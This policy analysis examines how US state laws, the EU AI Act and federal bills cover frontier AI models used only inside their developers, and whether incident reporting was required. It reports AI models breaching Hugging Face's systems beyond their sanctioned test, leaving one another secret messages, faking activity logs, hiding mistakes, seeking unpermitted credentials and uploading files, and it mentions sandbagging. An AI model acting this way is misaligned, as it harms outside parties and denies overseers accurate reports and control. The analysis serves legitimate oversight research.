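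In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. They describe a system in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. They think California's early decisions will shape the system for years, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such AI would probably be used inside its developer first, so the state might have to rely on internal-use summaries to detect it early.

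Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the California office that receives the summaries, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI.

Kwon and Casper are more critical, although they consider the California and New York laws the most explicit attempts to cover internal deployment among those they compared. They point out that neither law defines which changes to an internal model require a new disclosure between summaries. A developer could assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the developer considered each change minor, the state might receive no disclosure until the next summary, which could leave out the underlying test data.

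They wrote before Illinois passed its law, which partly addresses another of their complaints, that nobody independent checks what developers report. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies annual outside audits as the most significant difference between the three laws. The audits will cover the internal-use duties as well as the transparency reports. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but California's legislators removed that requirement. A New York State Senate bill would add outside verification to the RAISE Act.

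California is considering going further. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that supports both bills, describes AB 1 and SB 27, introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the computing power developers use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It would therefore restrict internal use directly, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to plan for it and report on it. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

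## Does the EU AI Act reach a model that never leaves its developer?

Unlike the US state laws, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, does not explicitly mention internal use. Whether it covers a model that only its developer uses depends on several definitions read together, and lawyers disagree about the result. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, believes that the Act covers some models used only internally, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

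### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Under *Recital 97*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, the weights of Mythos Preview are a model. The agent that Anthropic's staff used for coding, with its tools and permissions, is a system built on that model.

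The rules for an AI system depend on what people use it for. The strictest apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission notes that most systems carry no additional legal obligations.

The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the use. Providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the market, must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission lists further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. Providers of these models must:

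- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it
- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

A coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so a regulator would learn little about it if the Act covered only the system and not the model. The dispute over internal use therefore matters mainly for the duties on models.

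### Scope and definitions

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its main provisions on scope (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. It also covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market, but does not mention putting a model into service. Article 2(1)(b) adds organisations in the EU that use AI systems, which the Act calls "deployers". Article 2(1)(c) adds providers and deployers elsewhere if someone in the EU uses a system's output.

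Article 3 defines the two triggers:

- **Placing on the market**, in points (9) and (10), means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free of charge.
- **Putting into service**, in point (11), means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

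A company that builds an AI system for its own staff in Paris therefore seems to put that system into service. It is less clear whether the company also places the underlying model on the market.

Under Recital 97, a provider's own model should count as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

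### The two research exclusions

Article 2(6) concerns research done with a model. It excludes from the Act any model or system that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on the model or system itself, before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Technical Pursuit's licence made a similar distinction by exempting the study of a program but not its use to study something else.

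A developer might invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", for a model that automates its AI research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) considers the exclusion too narrow for most such models. The word "sole" rules out a model with several purposes, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

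The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result, but not a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient.

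The analogy is imperfect, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded and applied work. It is also unclear what happens when a company puts a general-purpose model into a system built only for science. Still, a company that uses its best general-purpose model to develop the next commercial one would struggle to show that it either trained or used the model solely for scientific purposes.

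### The argument for coverage

Pistillo's main argument combines Article 3(11) with Recital 97:

1. A developer that gives its EU staff an internal AI system puts the system into service for its own use.
2. Staff almost always use a frontier model through such a system, because the model needs tools and permissions to do useful work.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.

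The recital's exception for purely internal processes would probably not help a developer with a frontier model, because the recital goes on to keep models with systemic risk under the rules. The exception also supports the view that the Act can cover internal use. If internal use could never place a model on the market, the drafters would have had no reason to exempt some internal uses.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a company places a model on the market simply by using it in its own business. EU guidance on product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation extends a similar phrase to cover use in a company's own business. But this interpretation would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning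 of the words.

Another argument concerns the Act's purpose. Pistillo warns that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still cover internal systems built on narrower, less dangerous models. An opponent could avoid this inconsistency by accepting that the Act covers every internal system and arguing that it excludes only the general-purpose models inside them, though the regulator would then learn little about the most capable models.

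Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, because companies often use these systems internally.

### The argument against coverage

The main obstacle to applying the Act to a model that never leaves its developer is the text of Article 2(1)(a), which mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models. A court might conclude that the drafters left out "putting into service" for models on purpose. Pistillo speculates that they saw no need for it because Recital 97 already dealt with the matter.

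Unlike articles, recitals are not binding. They can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this principle to reject a broad research exemption in Recital 109, because the exemption would go further than Article 2(6). An opponent can use the same principle against Recital 97, which would make the duties on models begin with an event that Article 2(1)(a) mentions only for systems. Pistillo can reply that Recital 97 merely explains what "placing on the market" means.

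Another objection comes from Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. A developer whose staff use an unreleased model only for AI research could argue that it is not yet a general-purpose model. This argument rests on an article and not just a recital, but it holds only if internal use does not already count as placing the model on the market, which is the point in dispute.

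Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, wrote *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Küsters reads Article 2(8) as excluding testing before market entry. Article 55(1)(c)'s duty to report serious incidents, in Küsters's view, applies only to providers of models already on the market. The gap is structural, because developers carry out their most demanding tests before release. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code of Practice, guidance or a separate mechanism, how developers should report incidents in such tests.

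This objection is strongest for a model that only evaluators have used. It is weaker once staff rely on the model for daily work, because Article 2(8) excludes only activity before a model is placed on the market "or put into service". Pistillo therefore accepts that testing before any deployment is excluded, but argues that the exclusion ends when internal use begins.

### The Commission's guidance

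The European Commission largely supports applying the Act to the most capable models, even if they never leave their developers. Its March 2025 question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The document allows an exception only if the model is used purely for internal processes, does not affect people's rights and has no systemic risk. A frontier model above the compute threshold would normally fail the last condition.

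The European Commission published formal guidelines in July 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reproduces their examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it through a cloud service, building it into a chatbot and using it for certain internal processes. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines describes these internal processes as those essential to a product or service for third parties, or those that affect the rights of people in the EU. The FAQ does not repeat the special rule for models with systemic risk. The Commission says the guidelines are not binding but that it will base its enforcement on them.

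The Commission has said less about the period before a model reaches the market. In the March 2025 document, it argued that some duties apply during development despite Article 2(8), at least for models a company intends to release. For example, Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may come from developing a model. Companies also plan their computing needs in advance, so they can notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission promised to clarify this, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

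Based on the articles alone, the case against coverage is slightly stronger for models, because Article 2(1)(a) treats them differently from systems. But Recital 97 and the Commission's interpretation favour coverage, and the exception for internal processes makes little sense if models used only internally aren't covered. A developer that uses a systemic-risk model in the EU therefore takes a real legal risk by assuming the model is exempt.

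### Three cases

The table applies the two interpretations to an unreleased model with systemic risk. The last column is based on the view that the duties on models apply only once a model reaches someone outside the company.

| How the developer uses the model | If internal use can place a model on the market | If only release can |
|---|---|---|
| EU staff use it in a coding agent | The Act covers the agent and the model | The Act covers only the agent |
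| California staff use it, and no output reaches the EU | The Act covers neither | The Act covers neither |
| California staff use it and send research results to EU colleagues, who use them | The Act arguably covers the agent, but probably not the model | The Act arguably covers only the agent |
| Evaluators test it before anyone uses it for work | Testing is excluded until internal use begins | Testing is excluded until release |

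Suppose a US developer gives engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on an unreleased model. If the model counts as placed on the market, the company must have notified the Commission, and must assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. It must also publish a summary of the training content, which might be how the public first learns of the model. If the model does not count as placed on the market, the Act still covers the agent, but the company has few duties because a coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk.

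The Act applies to foreign providers that supply the EU market, so a developer's nationality does not matter. But a developer that uses its model only in California has not put a system built on the model into service in the EU, so Recital 97 gives no reason to treat it as placed on the EU market.

Pistillo argues that Article 2(1)(c) could cover a foreign developer if its EU staff use research that an internal system produced abroad. That provision refers only to AI systems, so it would not by itself trigger the Act's duties on models.

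A model in California might also do work that a European product depends on, such as checking every request to a chatbot for signs of misuse. The Commission's guidelines count some internal processes of this kind as placing a model on the market, but Orrick reports that the guidelines tie every example to the EU market. It is unclear whether the process must take place in the EU or whether selling the product there is enough.

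Both sides agree that the Act does not apply to ordinary testing of a model still under evaluation, as long as nobody uses the model for work. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

They disagree about when the exclusion ends, which matters because testing and use often overlap, as they did with Mythos Preview. The European Commission treats all stages of a model's development as the same model. If internal use counts as placing on the market, and staff in the EU were among the first users of such a model, Article 2(8) would no longer exclude later tests. If only release counts, the exclusion would last until the first outside customer in the EU received access.

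### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can meet the AI Act's rules on models. It is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

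Signatories to the Code agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. As Pistillo explains, Measures 1.2 and 4.2 allow them to continue developing, offering or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A signatory would therefore have to consider that ability during development, when its own researchers are likely to be the first to use it.

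The most detailed disclosure is the Model Report, which signatories prepare for the AI Office when they place a model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, it must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also describe the versions the company uses or sells and how their safeguards differ. Under Measure 7.3, the company must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any help from other AI systems.

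A Model Report could therefore give the AI Office much more information about internal use than a US transparency report has to give the public. But if only release counts as placing on the market, the AI Office would receive the report after months of internal use, and would receive none for a model that was never released. If internal use in the EU counts, the company would have to submit the report when that use began.

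The Code cannot settle which interpretation is right, because it only explains how to comply with duties that the Act imposes. A signatory that considers an internal model outside the Act can argue that the Code does not apply to that model either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission has held since then. The Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's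 SB 53. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, also puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. A typical internal coding agent fits this description. The office can order the company to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data. Its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff. If the company refuses to cooperate with a formal decision, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

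Officials may enter only premises in the EU, so they could inspect a developer's Dublin office but not its California headquarters. They would also need a reason to look. A required notification could give them one, but a developer that believes its internal model is exempt would not send it.

The AI Office has limited staff for such investigations. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has urged the Commission to use its new powers early, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models.

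## Did any law require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Probably no law required OpenAI to report the incident. California's SB 53 was the only US state law on frontier models in force at the time, and the state office that receives incident reports said this one did not qualify. One of the law's four categories of reportable incident may still have applied, but some of the evidence for it emerged only later. Whether EU law required a report depends partly on the unresolved dispute over models used only inside their developers.

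Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, its models gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company published a technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a research model it had never intended to release.

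### The four categories of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the law's definition to the Hugging Face breach. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would be the same under their laws once they take effect.

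Three of the four categories require actual harm:

- **Access to weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face incident.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The models' behaviour fits the law's description of such risks, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the damage came nowhere near the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
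- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.

Late amendments added the injury condition to the loss-of-control category, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post. Without that condition, the category might have covered the breach, though OpenAI could still have disputed this because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators on 10 August that the term had both technical and legal meanings. He said he could not yet classify the incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

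The fourth category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

**Deception.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the investigation could tell whether the models had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to complete their task. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that the models' agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception easier to argue, but the state would still have to show that the agents used it against OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

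KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" in the exclusion refers to deceiving the developer. On KQED's reading, a model could deceive its developer during almost any safety test without creating a duty to report.

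**Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do, and a breach with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties. California could cite OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" about agents taking dangerous actions that no human directed. But the law does not specify how large the increase in risk must be or what baseline to measure it against.

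Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to answer these questions before it knows whether it must report, although reports are meant to help answer them. The deadline has a similar problem. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day period starting then would have ended on 4 August. But if only later evidence of deception made the incident reportable, the company could argue that the period began later.

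The period could also have begun earlier. An internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised activity by an agent in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's discovery.

### A duty that does not depend on release

SB 53's duty to report incidents applies even to models that only their developer has used. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore did not depend on release. The obstacles to a reporting duty were the law's harm thresholds and its conditions about deception, evaluations and risk.

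A disclosure rule triggered by internal deployment instead of release might not have covered the incident either, even if the rule had no harm threshold. OpenAI was testing the research model, and such a rule might apply only once staff began using a model for the company's ordinary work.

The compute threshold can exclude other incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. One of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

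Anthropic found these cases after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. A reporting deadline that starts with discovery would not have started until Anthropic searched its logs. Meta disclosed similar incidents, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered California's law.

Even if the law had required OpenAI to report, California might have learned little. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The report could have arrived two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement, and it would have been exempt from public-records requests.

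Hugging Face detected this breach itself and had already reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. A mandatory report would matter more if the developer kept quiet and the victim never traced the intrusion.

### California's defence of a narrow duty

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He acknowledged the state had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary disclosure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports through its portal. Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether anyone had filed a report.

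Bauer-Kahan listed the law's thresholds for injuries, deaths and damage, and neither she nor Snow mentioned deception in that exchange. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed findings, and whether the incident fits the fourth category depends heavily on those findings. His statement is therefore weak evidence about that category.

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a reasonable argument against reporting every stolen password, but it is less convincing when a company's own models break into another business without human direction, which is close to the danger the law describes. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

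Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds, and Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson said the law "was designed to be updated". However, the annual review that SB 53 requires from 2027 covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so the legislature itself would probably have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

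### Would the vetoed SB 1047 have covered it?

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, Senate Bill No. 1047 (2024), in September 2024. The earlier bill would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it had several possible triggers. In July, he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

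His claim is plausible. Even if nobody was injured, SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, just as it could under SB 53's fourth category.

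Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models. An audit, unlike an incident report, could have found weak safeguards before the breach.

### OpenAI's request and its voluntary disclosures

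On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition of a serious incident, which includes conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

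This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of deception or physical harm. It would leave out a model that attacked only its developer's own systems. A duty to monitor does not oblige a company to tell anyone what it finds, so California would also have to add these events to its list of reportable incidents.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the change could protect OpenAI from competition because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He accepts that the precautions might be necessary anyway. The effect on competition would depend partly on whether the amendment covered every frontier developer or only the large ones.

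OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session, and the text of SB 53 had not changed by the end of November. In September, OpenAI also backed four other California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. In these incidents, its models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest happened the previous October. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

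OpenAI also said it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer, so these deadlines would probably not apply to another incident like the Hugging Face breach. But the company says it will favour disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, whereas under SB 53's fourth category that uncertainty is a reason not to report.

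Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what outsiders may examine. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour before and during the breach. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. The two organisations also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. By early September, Reuters had linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, involving a German website in May, that the company had not disclosed.

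### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. Lieu's office says the incident reports and preserved records the bill calls for would help people learn from failures. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model.

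Yet the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have required OpenAI to report this incident, because the bill counts incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is broader than SB 53's because it does not depend on what the test was designed to elicit. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis, notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the breach. The sponsors therefore did not write the exclusion in response to the breach.

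The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". A regulator could argue that the test stopped meeting this definition once the models reached another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

The bill also may not cover a model that hasn't been released. It applies to companies that operate an AI system, make "such technology" available to third parties and earn at least $500 million from it. If "such technology" means each model separately, a model that never leaves its developer isn't covered. If it means the company's AI technology in general, the research model could be covered because OpenAI sells other models. The bill would let the department clarify which companies and technology are covered, but not how an incident is defined.

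### Does hype lead to the wrong rules?

Law professor Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that OpenAI's account of the breach encouraged legislators to address the wrong problem. In her view, the company presented its models as extraordinarily capable, which made a failure of its own controls sound like an advertisement. A kill switch addresses a machine too powerful to contain, but Klonick thinks the incident calls instead for mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability for harm to third parties.

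OpenAI's later findings support much of this argument. The company conceded that it had not applied its usual safeguards to the evaluation, and estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But after Klonick wrote, Mission Local reported evidence that agents had faked activity logs, which suggests that the models' behaviour mattered too. Her case for reporting and audits does not depend on which explanation is right, because reports and audits could reveal both weak controls and dangerous behaviour.

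### State and federal investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach, according to Mission Local. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

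The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need to show that the breach met SB 53's definition. It can also use subpoenas to get much more detail than California's reporting form provides. But investigators have to know enough about a company's conduct to start asking questions, and they may have to rely on the victim, an employee or the company to learn of an incident inside a developer.

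## What could trigger disclosure instead of release?

An incident report reaches a regulator only after something has gone wrong. For the regulator to learn about a powerful internal model sooner, a legislature would have to tie a reporting duty to some other event. The table lists six possible triggers, what someone has to observe for each, and who decides that the duty has begun.

| Trigger | What someone has to observe | Who decides |
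|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations used or planned for training | The developer calculates it, and a regulator can check it against the hardware and the length of the run |
| Measured capability | The result of a test | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer |
| First working use | The day staff start using the model for work and not just evaluating it | The developer, from its access records |
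| Privileged tasks | The kind of work the model does | The developer, which has to classify the work |
| Large change | How far the model's abilities or access have moved since the last report | The developer, unless the law sets a measure |
| Calendar | The date | The law or the regulator |

### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need, so a disclosure duty based on compute can begin before anyone uses the model. A rule aimed at theft would need to start that early.

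The United States has tried a disclosure rule triggered by training compute. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, developers had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to release them. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require these reports regularly. It would have covered the development of frontier models, companies' cybersecurity measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities (Insurance Journal, 2024). It would also have covered large computing clusters, which could have helped officials notice a large training run that a developer had failed to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the regulation.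 The system lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the reports were useful.

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls it "an imperfect proxy for capability" because better algorithms may let developers match today's frontier models with less computing power. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can become far more capable if the developer uses more computing power to run it. A compute trigger would miss both kinds of improvement. It would also miss a change in what the company lets the model do, which doesn't alter the number of training operations.

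A compute trigger can also cover harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. Under a compute trigger, a developer would have to report an expensive training run even if it produced a mediocre model.

Lawmakers often add a financial test to keep small companies out. ARI would cover developers that have started training a model above 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft federal bill with a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. Unlike a revenue test, ARI's spending test would cover a research company with rich investors and no customers.

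### Measured capabilities

A model's capabilities could trigger disclosure, and they are more closely tied to the danger than its release is. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June, that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

A duty to report dangerous abilities depends on someone running the right test, because a developer that never looks for them has nothing to report. Required testing would reduce this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

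Tests can also fail to show what a model can do. Delaney and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide its abilities. They also note that the leading models now score so well on many older benchmarks that the results barely distinguish them. Charnock and colleagues think this may soon be true of RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test skill in AI research and software engineering. If a law based its threshold on an old benchmark, every new model would trigger disclosure, not just the unusual ones.

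Under ARI's blueprint, developers would write much of this trigger themselves. Each developer's safety framework would state which test results or behaviours require a response and when the company must notify federal authorities. A federal regulator would set and periodically update minimum standards for the frameworks. Thresholds could then change without a new law, but the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a bad one.

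### Working use and privileged tasks

A rule could require disclosure when a developer's staff first use a model for work, which is the closest internal equivalent of release. A company that controls access to its models can normally date that first use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. This trigger would miss a model that only evaluators have used, such as the OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face breach. It would also come too late if someone stole the weights before staff had access.

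A disclosure rule triggered by a model's first day of use would cover many models of little interest, because developers constantly make and discard experimental versions. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report only on the riskiest of several similar models, with a note explaining why the report's reasoning also applies to the others.

The timing of the report is another difficulty. If the law required it before first use, the safety team would be under pressure to write it quickly because colleagues would be waiting for the model. A deadline two weeks after first use would give the team more time, but the state would learn about the model after the risk had begun.

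Some proposals focus on what the model does. A duty based on Charnock and colleagues' definition would cover models used for privileged tasks such as AI research. It would not cover a model that only tidied up emails, or one that an employee secretly used to plan a biological attack, although Delaney and colleagues consider that kind of misuse one of the main dangers of internal models.

The definition also covers models sold to the public, so an ordinary coding assistant would count once an engineer used it on training code. Nearly every capable model at a leading developer would soon qualify, so the category may work better for deciding what a report should cover than when it is due.

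A legislature could instead set a threshold for how much of a developer's AI research is automated. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes identifying the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Developers that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to shift computing power and staff to new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. The proposal concerns how developers allocate resources, but the same thresholds could trigger a duty to report.

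Anthropic has drawn a similar line for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. Anthropic calls this delay an experiment and has not promised to disclose anything as part of it.

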